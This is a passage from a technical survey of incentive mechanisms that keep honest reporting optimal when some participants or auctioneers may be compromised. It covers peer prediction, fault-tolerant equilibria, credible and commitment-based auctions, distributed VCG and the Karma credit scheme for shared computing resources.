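| Honest | 0.54 | 0 | −0.74 |
| Always reports "cat" | −0.10 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Always reports the opposite of what it sees | −0.74 | 0 | 0.54 |

Honest reporting is optimal only in the first row. The second row also shows that the rule has an untruthful equilibrium. If both agents always report "cat", each earns 1, more than honest agents earn, and neither can gain by changing its own reports.

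Some peer-prediction rules give stronger guarantees. Han and colleagues cite a 2024 design by Kong that makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy by comparing reports across many tasks. But no design can rule out agents who consistently swap the labels if it starts without knowledge of the agents' observations.

### How much doubt honesty can tolerate

An agent more often suspects that another participant may be compromised than knows it. If it thinks the chance is small enough, honest reporting can still be its best strategy.

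Take a rule with a finite set of possible reports. Let m be the least by which truth beats any lie, on average, when all the others are honest. Let R be the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs the agent could receive, and e the probability that at least one other participant is compromised. Even in that case, a lie can't beat the truth by more than R. The average advantage of truth over any lie is therefore at least

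(1 − e)m − eR

This is zero or more whenever e ≤ m/(m + R).

The derivation assumes that whether a participant is compromised is unrelated to the honest participants' types, since otherwise the averages used to calculate m would change. If the inequality holds for every strategic participant, the possibility that others are compromised gives none of them a reason to lie.

For example, if m is 0.5 and R is 10, truth stays optimal as long as e is at most 0.5/10.5, or about 4.8 per cent. With nine other participants, each compromised independently with probability 0.5 per cent, e is 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4 per cent, which is within the bound. Raising each probability to 1 per cent would push e over the bound, to about 8.6 per cent. So would adding a tenth other participant at 0.5 per cent, which would raise e to 4.9 per cent. If a single shared flaw compromised either all nine or none of them,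 e would be only 0.5 per cent, although the attack might then be more damaging.

The bound is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes that any compromise does the worst possible harm. In the labelling example, m is 0.54 and payoffs run from −1.1 to 1, so the bound is about 20 per cent. But if a compromised partner always reports "cat", honesty remains the best policy until e reaches about 33 per cent.

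When reports are continuous, the bound usually doesn't help, because an agent loses almost nothing by telling a small enough lie. In the half-price auction from the first section, suppose A's value is 10. If B is honest, understating by d costs A d²/20 on average. If B is compromised and always reports 2, understating by d saves A d/2. For a small enough d, the saving outweighs the cost, however unlikely the compromise is. If the probability of compromise, e, is 5 per cent, A's best report is about 9.74.

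That lie raises A's expected payoff only from 5 to 5.003, so A loses little by being honest. The operator could make honesty optimal again by accepting only whole numbers. The smallest lie would then lower A's payoff by 0.05 when B is honest, and reporting 10 would remain A's best choice against this attack until e reached about 9 per cent. The general bound, with m = 0.05 and R = 10, guarantees that honesty is optimal only up to 0.5 per cent.

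An operator can also widen the margin by paying more. In the labelling example, Han and colleagues show that the cheapest workable payment is 5/32 for agreement and −5/32 for disagreement. Honest agents then earn exactly the cost of looking, so m is zero, and any chance that the partner always reports "cat" makes it better to answer "cat" without looking. Payments of 1 and −1 leave room for error. If both agents are 80 per cent accurate instead of 90, honest work still earns 0.26 after the cost of looking, whereas the smaller payments no longer cover that cost.

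Han and colleagues prove a general version of this for operators who have misjudged how the agents' observations are related. The operator sets payments so that honest work earns at least its cost plus a margin δ, a lie earns at most the cost minus δ, and a guess made without looking earns at most −δ. If κ is the largest possible payment or charge, honest work still covers its cost, and neither lying nor guessing does better, as long as the partner's reports shift by no more than δ/(2κ). This shift is measured by total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. A partner compromised with probability e shifts its reports by at most e, so the theorem also applies when e ≤ δ/(2κ). Han and colleagues show that δ/(2κ) never exceeds one half, and a margin of δ adds at least δ to the expected payment.

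### Eliaz's fault-tolerant implementation

To use the tolerance bound, an agent has to estimate the probability of compromise. Eliaz instead assumes that at most k players are faulty, whether mistaken or malicious. Nobody knows which players are faulty, exactly how many there are, or what they will do.

Let s* be a list of strategies, one for each of n players. It is a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium if

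uᵢ(s*ᵢ, a_M, s*_rest) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, a_M, s*_rest)

for every player i, every alternative bᵢ, every set M of at most k other players, and every combination of actions a_M those players might take. The remaining players keep to s*. With k = 0, this is ordinary Nash equilibrium. With k = n − 1, each strategy must be a best response to anything the others do, so it is a dominant strategy. The values between cover cases where truth is safe against a few liars but not against many.

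Eliaz's fault-tolerant implementation also requires that the outcome remain one the operator considers right whenever at least n − k players follow their equilibrium strategies. A second-price auction can fail this requirement if the operator wants to give the block to the agent that values it most. A single faulty bidder can win the block by bidding more than anyone's true value, even though every honest bidder made the right choice.

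Whether this is possible depends on the choice rule, which lists the right outcomes for every set of preferences. Eliaz uses two conditions:

- k-monotonicity applies when an outcome c is right for one set of preferences but not for another. There must then be an alternative b and a group of at least k + 1 players who all liked c at least as much as b under the first set, while at least one of them prefers b under the second.
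- No veto power means that if at least n − 1 players rank an outcome top, the choice rule must count it as right.

By the main theorem, any choice rule with both properties has a fault-tolerant implementation if there are at least three players and k is less than n/2 − 1. This guarantees tolerance of two faults with seven players, one with five, and none with four. No mechanism can implement the dictatorship choice rule for any positive k, because the dictator may be the faulty player.

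Eliaz assumes that the players know one another's preferences and only the operator does not. The proof uses this knowledge to cross-check their reports. Each player announces everyone's preferences, an outcome and a whole number. With seven players and k = 2, the operator applies these rules:

1. If at least five players announce the same preferences and the same outcome, and that outcome is right for those preferences, it stands.
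2. If exactly four do, their outcome stands unless the other three unite behind a different announcement. The three get their outcome only if, according to the preferences the four announced, none of them likes it better than the outcome they are challenging.
3. In all other cases, the player who announced the largest number gets the outcome they named.

At least one of any three challengers is not faulty, and that player gains nothing from the challenge if the four told the truth. If everyone has settled on false preferences that lead to a wrong outcome, k-monotonicity ensures that some player would want to join a challenge. The third rule makes widespread disagreement unstable, because each player could get their favourite outcome by naming a larger number.

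Eliaz gives a simpler mechanism for a single indivisible item. For example, seven research teams might all know which of them most needs a block of accelerator time. Each team most wants the block for itself, then for the neediest team, and would rather nobody had it than any other team. Each team names a recipient, and if five agree, the team they named gets the block. If only four agree, their choice still stands unless the other three all name the same team and it is not one of those three. Two compromised teams can't change the result by themselves. An honest team could help them overturn it, but only by giving the block to another team that it thinks should not have it.

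The result depends on everyone knowing k. Eliaz notes that a mechanism built for one value of k may not work for a smaller one. Such a mechanism may also have ordinary Nash equilibria with wrong outcomes, which remain equilibria if every player is confident that nobody is faulty. Eliaz suggests a version in which each player is faulty with a small probability, but leaves it to future work.

*Fault Tolerant Bayesian Implementation in Exchange Economies* (Doghmi and Ziad, 2007) extends the theorem to players with different information. It keeps the limit of n/2 − 1 and adds the condition that no information be exclusive, meaning that any k players must be able to work out the full state of the world by pooling what they know. If k = 1, every player must already know the full state. The auction with private signals above does not meet this condition, because A can learn what B knows only from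 B.

### Robustness and immunity

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* describes a (k, t)-robust equilibrium, in which no group of up to k players can gain by deviating together and up to t compromised players cannot harm the others. Eliaz instead uses k for the number of faulty players.

The second part is immunity. A list of strategies s* is t-immune if

uᵢ(a_T, s*_rest) ≥ uᵢ(s*)

for every set T of at most t players, everything a_T those players might do, and every player i outside T. Unlike Eliaz's inequality, this one compares the same player's payoff with and without the faults.

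*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* describes a group of bargainers. If everyone stays to bargain, each gets 2. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays after somebody has left gets 0. Everyone staying is an equilibrium, and no coalition can gain by leaving, but if one irrational player goes home, those who stay get 0 instead of 2. The equilibrium also fails Eliaz's test for k = 1, because once somebody has left, the others would do better to leave too.

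Under a strategy-proof rule, honest reporting is a best response whatever the others report, so it satisfies Eliaz's inequality for every k up to n − 1. But a strategy-proof rule is not necessarily immune, since one inflated report left an honest participant worse off in the earlier second-price and max-min examples.

The fixed equal split is immune for every t because the operator ignores the reports, but it wastes capacity. If a rule gives more of a scarce resource to those who report greater need, a compromised participant can usually take some of it from others by exaggerating.

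In general, (k, t)-robust equilibria do not exist, but a trusted mediator can sometimes make one possible. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a mediator could collect the bids and announce only the result. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* lists conditions under which the players can replace the mediator by exchanging messages. The last two columns give the smallest number of players that meets each condition.

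| Condition | What else the players need | Minimum n for k = 1, t = 1 | Minimum n for k = 1, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | Nothing, not even knowledge of one another's utilities | 7 | 10 |
| n > 2k + 3t | Known utilities and a way to punish a player caught deviating | 6 | 9 |
| n > 2k + 2t | A broadcast channel, and the replacement is only approximate | 5 | 7 |

With fewer players than a row requires, no general replacement for the mediator exists under that row's assumptions. The exchange of messages ends within a fixed time in the first case, while in the second it has no fixed limit but takes constant expected time. These thresholds only cover replacing the mediator, so the equilibrium must already be robust with the mediator.

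### Large games

In the tolerance bound, a single compromised participant can make an honest one lose the full range R. In a system with thousands of participants, each may have far less influence.

Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, measure this influence as the most that a change in one player's action can alter another's payoff, here called s. If t players deviate, the payoff from truth falls by at most ts and the payoff from a lie rises by at most ts, so a lie gains at most 2ts relative to truth. If truth started with an advantage of m, it remains optimal as long as t is at most m/(2s). When s shrinks in proportion to 1/n, this limit on t grows in proportion to n.

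Gradwohl and Reingold prove results of this kind for equilibria in general, including those where telling the truth has no advantage to begin with. They call an equilibrium (t, ε)-fault-tolerant if no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy when any t others behave arbitrarily. In games where each player has little influence, every Nash equilibrium has this property, with t proportional to the number of players for any fixed ε.

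Gradwohl and Kalai illustrate the point with people deciding whether to go out during a pandemic. Suppose there are 101 people, staying at home is worth 0.4, and going out is worth 1 minus the share of the others who are out. In the symmetric equilibrium, each person goes out with probability 0.6. If five people always go out instead, the expected share of others outside rises from 60 to 62 per cent for everyone else, and going out is worth 0.38 instead of 0.4. Any of the others who knew this could gain only 0.012 by switching to always staying at home.

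Having many participants does not by itself give this protection. In an auction for one block, a single bid can turn a winner into a loser however many bidders there are, so s does not shrink as the auction grows. This is a problem for the half-price auction but not for the second-price auction. Gradwohl and Reingold prove a weaker result for anonymous games, in which payoffs depend on how many players take each action, not on who takes it. Such games have at least one (t, ε)-fault-tolerant equilibrium, with t growing as the square root of n, even if individual players have a lot of influence. The theorem does not establish that honest reporting is that equilibrium. *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2020) studies the same class of games and calls an equilibrium α-tolerant if it withstands a given number of faults.

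Gradwohl and Kalai also warn that many robustness results for large games assume that players' types are independent. In one of their examples, most players learn whether that evening's television programme is good and stay at home if it is. The size of the crowd outside then depends on one shared fact, so a player who did not know it may regret their choice afterwards, however large the population is.

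### A small chance of an honest observer

In the cases so far, most participants are honest and a few may not be. In peer prediction, everybody may also have settled on an untruthful equilibrium, and a few honest participants might then be enough to break it.

*Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that pay independent owners to provide services such as bandwidth or sensor readings. In one application, an owner claims that a server is in a certain place, and observers estimate their distance from it by timing its replies. The owner can make the server seem further away by delaying a reply, but can't make it seem closer. The observers may also lie about their measurements.

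A rule can make honesty strictly best for everyone only if no pattern of measurements fits two different true locations. When the measurements are distances, this means the server must lie in the area enclosed by the observers. Any false location within that area is closer to at least one observer than the true location is, and the server's owner cannot fake a shorter distance.

When this condition holds, the operator pairs each observer with a random partner and asks it to predict the partner's report. Observers earn more for accurate predictions, lose money if the pair's predictions are inconsistent, and receive a bonus if all observers infer the same location. The owner earns the most on average by stating the true distribution of the measurements. Milionis and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is then an equilibrium, and that for any less informative equilibrium there is a truthful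 one with a higher total expected payoff.

They also claim that truth is the only equilibrium if there is any positive probability that some observer reports truthfully whatever the payments are. The network's owner might run such an observer. They reason that every liar then risks being paired with an honest observer and losing money. They compare this to earlier work on peer grading, where checking a small share of the grades against a trusted evaluator is enough to keep graders honest.

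The argument for uniqueness is incomplete. It compares what an observer earns by lying with what it would earn in the truthful equilibrium. To rule out an untruthful equilibrium, the argument must show that some observer would gain by becoming honest while the others keep lying.

In the cat-and-tiger example, those two comparisons lead to different conclusions. Suppose everybody reports "cat" without looking, except that an agent's partner is honest with probability p. Reporting "cat" earns 1 − p on average, while looking and reporting honestly earns 0.64p − 0.1. Honesty earns more only if p is above about 67 per cent, so a small chance of an honest partner leaves the untruthful equilibrium in place. Under the payments of Milionis and colleagues, by contrast, uninformative reporting earns less than the truth when everyone does it. That removes one attraction of lying together, but it does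 not by itself show that a lone observer would gain by switching to the truth.

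## Manipulators who see a report before they act

The proof that honest bidding is best in a second-price auction takes the rival bids as fixed, so it fails if someone can choose a rival bid after seeing the honest one. Suppose an item is worth 10 to A, who bids 10, while B bids 7. A dishonest auctioneer opens the bids early and enters a fake bid of 9.99. A still wins, but pays 9.99 and gains 0.01 instead of 3. If A had bid 7.01, the auctioneer could have pushed the price no higher than about 7, and A would have gained about 3. A rival who saw A's bid could do the same. AI agents that share a message board may be able to see each other's bids this way, and in repeated auctions rivals can also react in later rounds.

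### Where the dominance proof fails

Let ρ(rᵢ) be the reports that the others send when participant i reports rᵢ. Leaving the true types out of the notation, i's gain from reporting rᵢ instead of the truth tᵢ is

uᵢ(rᵢ, ρ(rᵢ)) − uᵢ(tᵢ, ρ(tᵢ)) = [uᵢ(rᵢ, ρ(tᵢ)) − uᵢ(tᵢ, ρ(tᵢ))] + [uᵢ(rᵢ, ρ(rᵢ)) − uᵢ(rᵢ, ρ(tᵢ))]

Strategy-proofness guarantees that the first bracket is never positive, because that bracket holds the others' reports fixed at ρ(tᵢ). It doesn't limit the second bracket, which is what i gains because the others react differently to the lie. When A bids 7.01 instead of 10, the first bracket is −0.01, since a bid of 7.01 would lose to 9.99, and the second is about 3.

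An auctioneer who always enters a bid just below A's in effect turns the sale into a first-price auction. If B is honest and its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, A should bid about 5. If A thinks the auctioneer cheats with probability q, its expected payoff from a bid of b is b − (1 + q)b²/20, which is largest at b = 10/(1 + q). At q = 5 per cent, the best bid is about 9.52, and it earns 4.76, compared with 4.75 for an honest bid of 10. At q = 50 per cent, the best bid is 6.67, and it earns 3.33, compared with 2.50 for an honest bid.

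Rules without payments have the same weakness. In the max-min example, with 12 units to share, suppose a compromised C asks for 10 units whenever A asks for more than 5, and otherwise asks for 2. A then gets 4 units if it honestly asks for 10, but 5 if it asks for only 5.

Leaks are not always harmful. Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, call an equilibrium leakage-proof if no player conditions its actions on leaked information. Second-price and ascending auctions have this property, but first-price auctions may not. If B learns that A has bid 5 in a first-price auction, B can win by bidding slightly more. In a second-price auction, B still does best by bidding its own value, whatever it learns about A's bid. A leak there is dangerous if it reaches a compromised rival or someone who gains when A pays more, as the auctioneer usually does.

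### Credible mechanisms

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies an auctioneer who communicates privately with each bidder. A bidder sees only its own messages, whether it wins and what it pays. A deviation from the rules is "safe" if what each bidder sees is consistent with the auctioneer following the rules, given some possible values for the other bidders. Charging A 9.99 is safe because, as far as A can tell, another bidder could have bid 9.99. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation raises the auctioneer's expected payoff.

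Such cheating does happen. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot in what was supposed to be a second-price auction. They also cite a 2017 trade report that some online advertising auctioneers raised their minimum prices after seeing the bids.

Their main theorem concerns optimal auctions, which earn the seller the highest expected revenue possible when bidders act in their own interest and can decline to take part. It assumes that bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution, that this distribution meets a standard regularity condition, and that only the winner pays. Under these assumptions, no optimal auction is static, strategy-proof and credible at once. "Static" means that each bidder acts only once, without knowing what the others have done. An optimal auction can have any two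 of these properties, and for each pair, the only optimal auction with both is a familiar format, given some technical conditions in the case of the ascending auction. The reserve in the table is a minimum price.

| Format | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction with optimal reserve | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price auction with optimal reserve | Yes | Yes | No |
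| Ascending auction with optimal reserve | No | Yes | Yes |

Credibility and strategy-proofness conflict because each restricts what the winner's price can depend on. If the same bid in a static auction could win at two different prices, depending on the rivals' bids, the auctioneer would always charge the higher one. In a credible static auction, the winner's price therefore depends only on its own bid. But by the taxation principle, a winner in a strategy-proof auction cannot change its price by changing its bid. Only a constant price satisfies both requirements. For example, an operator could offer the block at a fixed price of 6 to the first agent on a fixed list who accepts. This rule is static, strategy-proof and credible, but it is not optimal, because it earns only 6 even when two agents would both pay more.

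The theorem assumes that the auctioneer wants revenue, which may not be true of an operator who divides computing time within one organisation. Akbarpour and Li say their results would need only small changes if the auctioneer cared about a weighted average of revenue and social welfare.

### Ascending auctions

In an ascending auction, the price rises in steps, and each bidder either accepts the new price or quits for good. The last bidder left pays the price it last accepted. A should accept prices up to 10 and then quit. If it quits earlier, it is certain to get zero, while staying in until 10 can't lead to a loss. Accepting a price above 10 can't lead to a gain.

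This makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, meaning that wherever truthful bidding and a deviation first differ, the worst outcome of bidding truthfully is at least as good as the best outcome of deviating. The argument also covers manipulators who react, because A behaves identically under both plans until that point, so nobody can have reacted differently before it. Akbarpour and Li use this to prove that truthful bidding is still a best response to any safe deviation by the auctioneer.

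The auctioneer can still invent bids to push the price up, but it no longer knows how high A will go. Suppose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, which makes the optimal reserve 5. B quits at 7, and A has accepted 7, so A's value is between 7 and 10. Stopping there earns the auctioneer 7. Pushing A to 8 earns 8 with probability 2/3 and nothing if A quits, because the auctioneer can't go back to B without B noticing. That averages about 5.33, less than the 7 from stopping.

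If there is no reserve and B quits at 3, the auctioneer gains by cheating. Stopping at 3 earns 3, while pushing A to 5 earns 5 with probability 5/7, an average of about 3.57. The ascending auction is therefore credible only if the announced reserve is the one that is best for the auctioneer.

First-price auctions can also lose credibility when the seller has private information. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives an example with two bidders, each with a value of 1 or 2, and a seller whose cost is 0 or 0.7. The optimal reserve is 1 for the low-cost seller and 2 for the high-cost one. A low-cost seller deals honestly with the first bidder and receives a bid of 5/3. If the seller is also honest with the second bidder, revenue is 5/3 whatever that bidder does. But if the seller claims the reserve is 2, the second bidder pays 2 half the time, and expected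 revenue rises to 11/6. The second bidder can't detect the lie, because a high-cost seller would have said the same.

A first bidder who expects this will bid less, so the seller earns less than it would if it could commit to the rules. Banchio and colleagues prove that no static optimal auction is credible when bidders' values and the seller's private cost can lie anywhere in a common range, although the optimal ascending auction remains credible. Publicly announcing the reserve price makes the first-price auction credible again, unless the seller can strike a deal with a bidder before the announcement.

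*Very Credible Auction* (2026) identifies another weakness of first-price auctions. Suppose A bids 5 for a block worth 10 to it and wins, but the auctioneer then demands 8. A would rather pay 8 than lose the block. The usual claim that first-price auctions are credible assumes that A can commit to refusing such a demand.

### Sealed bids and cryptographic commitments

If all bidders announced their bids publicly at the same moment, nobody could react to anyone else's bid, and the auctioneer could not misstate the bids. But bidders often want to keep their values private, and an ascending auction can take too many rounds for settings such as online advertising, where a sale must finish within milliseconds. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) proposes a faster auction that uses cryptographic commitments, which are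 coded messages that fix a bid without revealing it. In the first round, every bidder sends a commitment, and the auctioneer forwards it to the others. In the second, the bidders reveal their bids, and anyone can check that they match the commitments.

The auctioneer can no longer choose a fake bid after seeing A's, but it can commit to fake bids in advance and reveal only the useful ones. The auction must be able to continue when a bid stays hidden, or an attacker could block every sale by committing and then disappearing. Suppose the auctioneer treats hidden bids as zero, and a single buyer's value is equally likely to be 1 or 2. An honest auctioneer with a reserve of 1 earns 1. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of 2, reveals it if the buyer bids 2, hides it if the buyer bids 1, and earns 1.5 on average.

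Ferreira and Weinberg propose fining anyone who hides a bid and giving the money to the winner. If the fine is 1 and the buyer's value is 1, the auctioneer earns nothing either way. If it reveals the fake bid, it makes no sale, and if it hides the bid, the fine cancels the buyer's payment. Its expected revenue is back to 1, so it gains nothing by cheating.

The fine needed depends on how likely very high values are. If they become rare fast enough, by a condition Ferreira and Weinberg define, a fine equal to the optimal reserve is enough for any number of bidders. For distributions with somewhat heavier tails, their guarantee uses a fine that grows with the number of bidders, and the auctioneer may still gain a little by cheating.

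No fine works if the probability that a value exceeds x is 1/x. The auctioneer can then commit to a series of fake bids, each far above the last. If the buyer bids below all of them, the auctioneer reveals them all and pays no fine. Otherwise, the auctioneer hides only the fake bids above the buyer's. Each fake bid adds almost 1 to expected revenue, and the buyer's bid reaches the lowest one so rarely that the expected fines are tiny.

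The coding scheme must also stop bidders from turning one another's commitments into new ones. With some schemes, a rival could turn A's commitment to 10 into a valid commitment to 9.99 without knowing either number, then reveal the 9.99 after A reveals the 10. Ferreira and Weinberg assume that the scheme prevents this and that participants lack the computing power to break it.

Even with such a scheme, honest bidding is not a dominant strategy. Ferreira and Weinberg describe a rival that commits to an unbeatable bid and hides it only if it receives one particular commitment from the other bidder. The other bidder could win by sending this commitment but would lose by bidding honestly. Ferreira and Weinberg call their auction strategy-proof, but their proof shows that it is ex post incentive compatible, which assumes the other bidders are truthful too.

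### Rules that participants can check

Publishing the final price does not expose a fake second bid, because each losing bidder may think another bidder made it. Akbarpour and Li show that comparing records after the auction makes a second-price auction credible only if every bidder takes part. If one refuses, the auctioneer can attribute the fake bid to that bidder.

Participants may also want to check that the published rule rewards honesty. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (Brânzei and Procaccia, 2014) studies rules for placing a facility on a line when each agent wants it as close as possible to its own location. If agents at 2, 4 and 9 report honestly and the rule takes the average, the facility goes to 5, but the agent at 9 could move it to 9 by reporting 21. If the rule takes the median, the facility goes to 4, and no agent can bring it closer to itself by lying.

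Brânzei and Procaccia write each rule as a decision tree, a series of comparisons between reported locations that leads to a final position. Their algorithm searches for a case where one agent benefits from changing its report while all other reports stay the same. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of agents and the size of the tree.

When the designer is restricted to small trees, the total distance under the best truthful deterministic rule can exceed the optimum by a factor that grows roughly as n/log n. Randomised rules can come as close to the optimum as the designer likes. The algorithm confirms that the published rule is truthful against fixed reports, but it can't check whether the operator follows that rule or lets somebody see the reports early.

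A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can make the operator follow the rule. In *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025), the contract calculates the allocation and payments from the revealed bids, and the operator can't alter either. The operator can still invent bids and hide some of them later, so the design requires enough collateral to make doing so unprofitable. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reports that Chitra and colleagues have since extended the commitment auction to any public broadcast channel, which removes the need for a blockchain. Akbarpour and Li caution that cryptographic systems are costly to build and that bidders may need to be convinced that they work as claimed.

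### Changing other participants' payments

Participants can also calculate the outcome together, so that nobody has to send all their private information to an operator. Under VCG, this gives them a new way to harm one another, because each participant's payment depends on what the others could have achieved without that participant, and the others calculate this themselves.

In the earlier meeting example, Alice pays 14 − 11 = 3 for Tuesday. Suppose Cory reports honestly when the three choose the day, but claims in the calculation without Alice that Monday is worth 100 to him. Tuesday still wins and Cory's payment doesn't change, but Alice's rises to 103 − 11 = 92. Her honest report is still her best one, because the lie raises her payment for every day by the same amount, but she would do better not to take part. If a central operator used one report from Cory for everything, the same lie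 would move the meeting to Monday and cut Cory's gain from 7 to 2.

Zhong and Angeli (2025), in *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, assume that every agent puts its own payoff first but also wants to lower everyone else's. They show that in any pure-strategy equilibrium of the basic distributed VCG mechanism, only one agent takes part, and it decides the outcome alone.

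Their remedy uses the gradients that agents calculate during the optimisation, which show how each agent's reported cost changes with the proposed outcome. A central unit collects the gradients from all the calculations and checks whether each agent's could come from a single convex cost function. If they could not, the agent pays a penalty of at least 1, which grows with the size of the mismatch. An agent could still evade this check by adding a constant to its reported costs in one calculation, because that leaves its gradients unchanged. A second check limits the size of that constant, so that the remaining damage is too small to make leaving worthwhile for others.

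Zhong and Angeli prove that, with enough rounds of calculation, honest reporting comes as close as desired to being a dominant strategy. In a simulation of four electric vehicles planning their charging, one agent became steadily more malicious, and its payoff fell faster than the others' did.

The proof assumes that agents avoid anything that might trigger the gradient check. This is reasonable for an agent that harms others only when it loses nothing by it, but a compromised agent may be willing to accept the penalty. The agents must also trust the central unit, which still chooses the outcome and sets the payments. The proof covers only agents that choose their false cost functions before the calculation begins. Zhong and Angeli leave to future work agents that watch their neighbours' messages and adjust their lies at each step.

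## Repeated sharing with credits

In the previous section, a manipulator needed to see somebody's report early. This is no longer necessary when the same agents share a resource over repeated rounds, because everyone can learn something about the first round before the second begins. The allocation rule may also keep records, so that what an agent receives in one round affects its claim in later ones. Both what agents learn and what the rule records can make honest reporting suboptimal, even under a rule that is strategy-proof in a single round.

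### How today's report affects later rounds

Aleksandrov and Walsh (2020), in *Strategy-proofness, Envy-freeness and Pareto efficiency in Online Fair Division with Additive Utilities*, study items that arrive one at a time and go immediately to one of the agents that bid for them. One rule, Balanced Like, gives each item to the bidder that has received the fewest items so far and breaks ties at random. Suppose A values the first item at 1 and the second at 5, and B wants both. If both bid honestly, each is equally likely to get the first item, and the other gets the second, so A's expected value is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. If A pretends not to want the first item, B gets it, and A is certain to get the second, worth 5.

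Aleksandrov and Walsh prove that any such record of past allocations creates this problem. Their setting has no payments, and an item that somebody wants always goes to an agent that bid for it. A rule is then strategy-proof exactly when an agent's chance of getting an item depends neither on its own earlier bids nor on the size of its current bid, as long as that bid is positive. A rule that makes up for an agent's earlier bad luck is not strategy-proof, because the agent's chance then depends on its earlier bids.

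Even if the rule keeps no records, other participants can base their requests on what happened in earlier rounds. Take the earlier max-min example, with 12 units per round, and suppose that in every round A can use 10 units, B 4 and C 2. C is compromised and asks for 2 units in the first round. If A asks for more than 5 in that round, C asks for 10 in every later one, and otherwise it keeps asking for 2. Over three rounds, an honest A gets 6, 4 and 4 units, a total of 14. If A asks for only 5 units in the first round and reports honestly after that, it gets 5, 6 and 6, a total of 17. Max-min fairness is strategy-proof within each round, but A gains by underreporting in the first because C's later requests depend on what A asked for then.

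A weaker standard ignores later rounds. Aleksandrov and Walsh call a rule online strategy-proof if no agent can raise its expected total through the current round by misreporting in that round, provided it was honest in all earlier rounds and the others have been honest throughout. Balanced Like meets this standard. When A pretends not to want the first item, it gives up an even chance of an item worth 1 and gains only in the next round. The standard suits agents that know nothing about the future, but it does not cover those that can plan ahead. Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2021), in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, describe it as "a very weak version of incentive compatibility".

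### Karma's credit algorithm

Operators keep records because a rule without them can be very unfair over time. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) examined computing workloads from Google and the database company Snowflake, and found that the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average for 40 to 70 per cent of users. If the operator applies max-min fairness afresh in each round, a user whose busy periods coincide with everyone else's gets much less than one with the same average demand and better timing. In the worst case the paper constructs, with n users, some receive n + 1 times as much as another.

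Applying max-min fairness once and keeping the resulting allocation is no better. In the paper's three-user example, a user who truthfully reports needing 1 unit at the start can use only 3 units over five rounds, but could use 5 by claiming to need 2.

Karma instead lets agents lend capacity they don't need and borrow it back later. Each of n agents has a fair share of f units per round. The operator guarantees each agent a fraction α of that share in every round and puts the rest into a common pool. Each round then runs as follows:

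1. Every agent receives (1 − α)f credits for the part of its fair share that went into the pool.
2. Every agent gets what it asked for, up to its guaranteed share of αf. An agent that asks for less than this donates the difference.
3. Among the agents that want more and still have credits, the one with the most credits gets the next unit and pays one credit for it.
4. That unit comes from a donor if any donated units remain, and the donor with the fewest credits earns the credit. Otherwise the unit comes from the pool, and nobody earns the credit.
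5. The operator repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has met every request or run out of units.

In the three-user example, the fair share is 2 units, half of it is guaranteed, and everyone starts with 6 credits. Each user wants 10 units in total over the five rounds. Each cell lists the figures for A, B and C in that order.

| Round | Units under periodic max-min | Units under Karma | Credits after the round |
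|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 6, 7, 11 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Total | 10, 9, 5 | 8, 8, 8 | |

The first three rounds are the same under both rules, because there is enough for everyone. In round 4, the users want more than the 6 units available. Max-min fairness splits the units equally, although C has received only 1 unit so far and A has received 6. Under Karma, C has the most credits and takes all 3 units in the pool. By the end, every user has received 8 units under Karma, whereas under periodic max-min fairness A has received twice as many as C.

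In tests on production workloads, Vuppalapati and colleagues found that Karma matched the average performance of periodic max-min fairness and reduced the disparity between users by a factor of up to about 2.4. Karma differs from the "karma economies" in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025), where users bid tokens for access and the results hold at a Nash equilibrium.

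### What a lie can gain

Vuppalapati and colleagues prove their incentive results for α = 0, where no agent is guaranteed any units and every unit costs a credit. Ranking agents by credits is then the same as ranking them by how little they have received, so the next unit always goes to the agent with the lowest total. The results also assume that no agent runs out of credits, which the operator can ensure by handing out a very large number at the start. An agent's useful allocation is the number of units it receives and can use.

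- Asking for more than it needs, in any round, never increases an agent's total useful allocation.
- Asking for less than it needs can increase that total by a factor of at most 1.5, and to achieve a gain the agent must know the future demands of all the others.
- If the agent is wrong about those demands, asking for less can cut its total by a factor of (n + 2)/2, for n of 3 or more.
- A colluding group gains nothing by asking for too much, and at most a factor of 2 by asking for too little.
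- Karma is online strategy-proof.

An agent may gain by asking for too little because of how the rule compares totals. Suppose four agents share 8 units per round. A can use 8 in each of three rounds, B can use 8 in the first and third, C can use 8 in the second, and D needs nothing.

| Agent | Units if A is honest | Units if A asks for 0 in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 | 0 + 4 + 6 = 10 |
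| B | 4 + 0 + 5 = 9 | 8 + 0 + 2 = 10 |
| C | 0 + 6 + 0 = 6 | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 |

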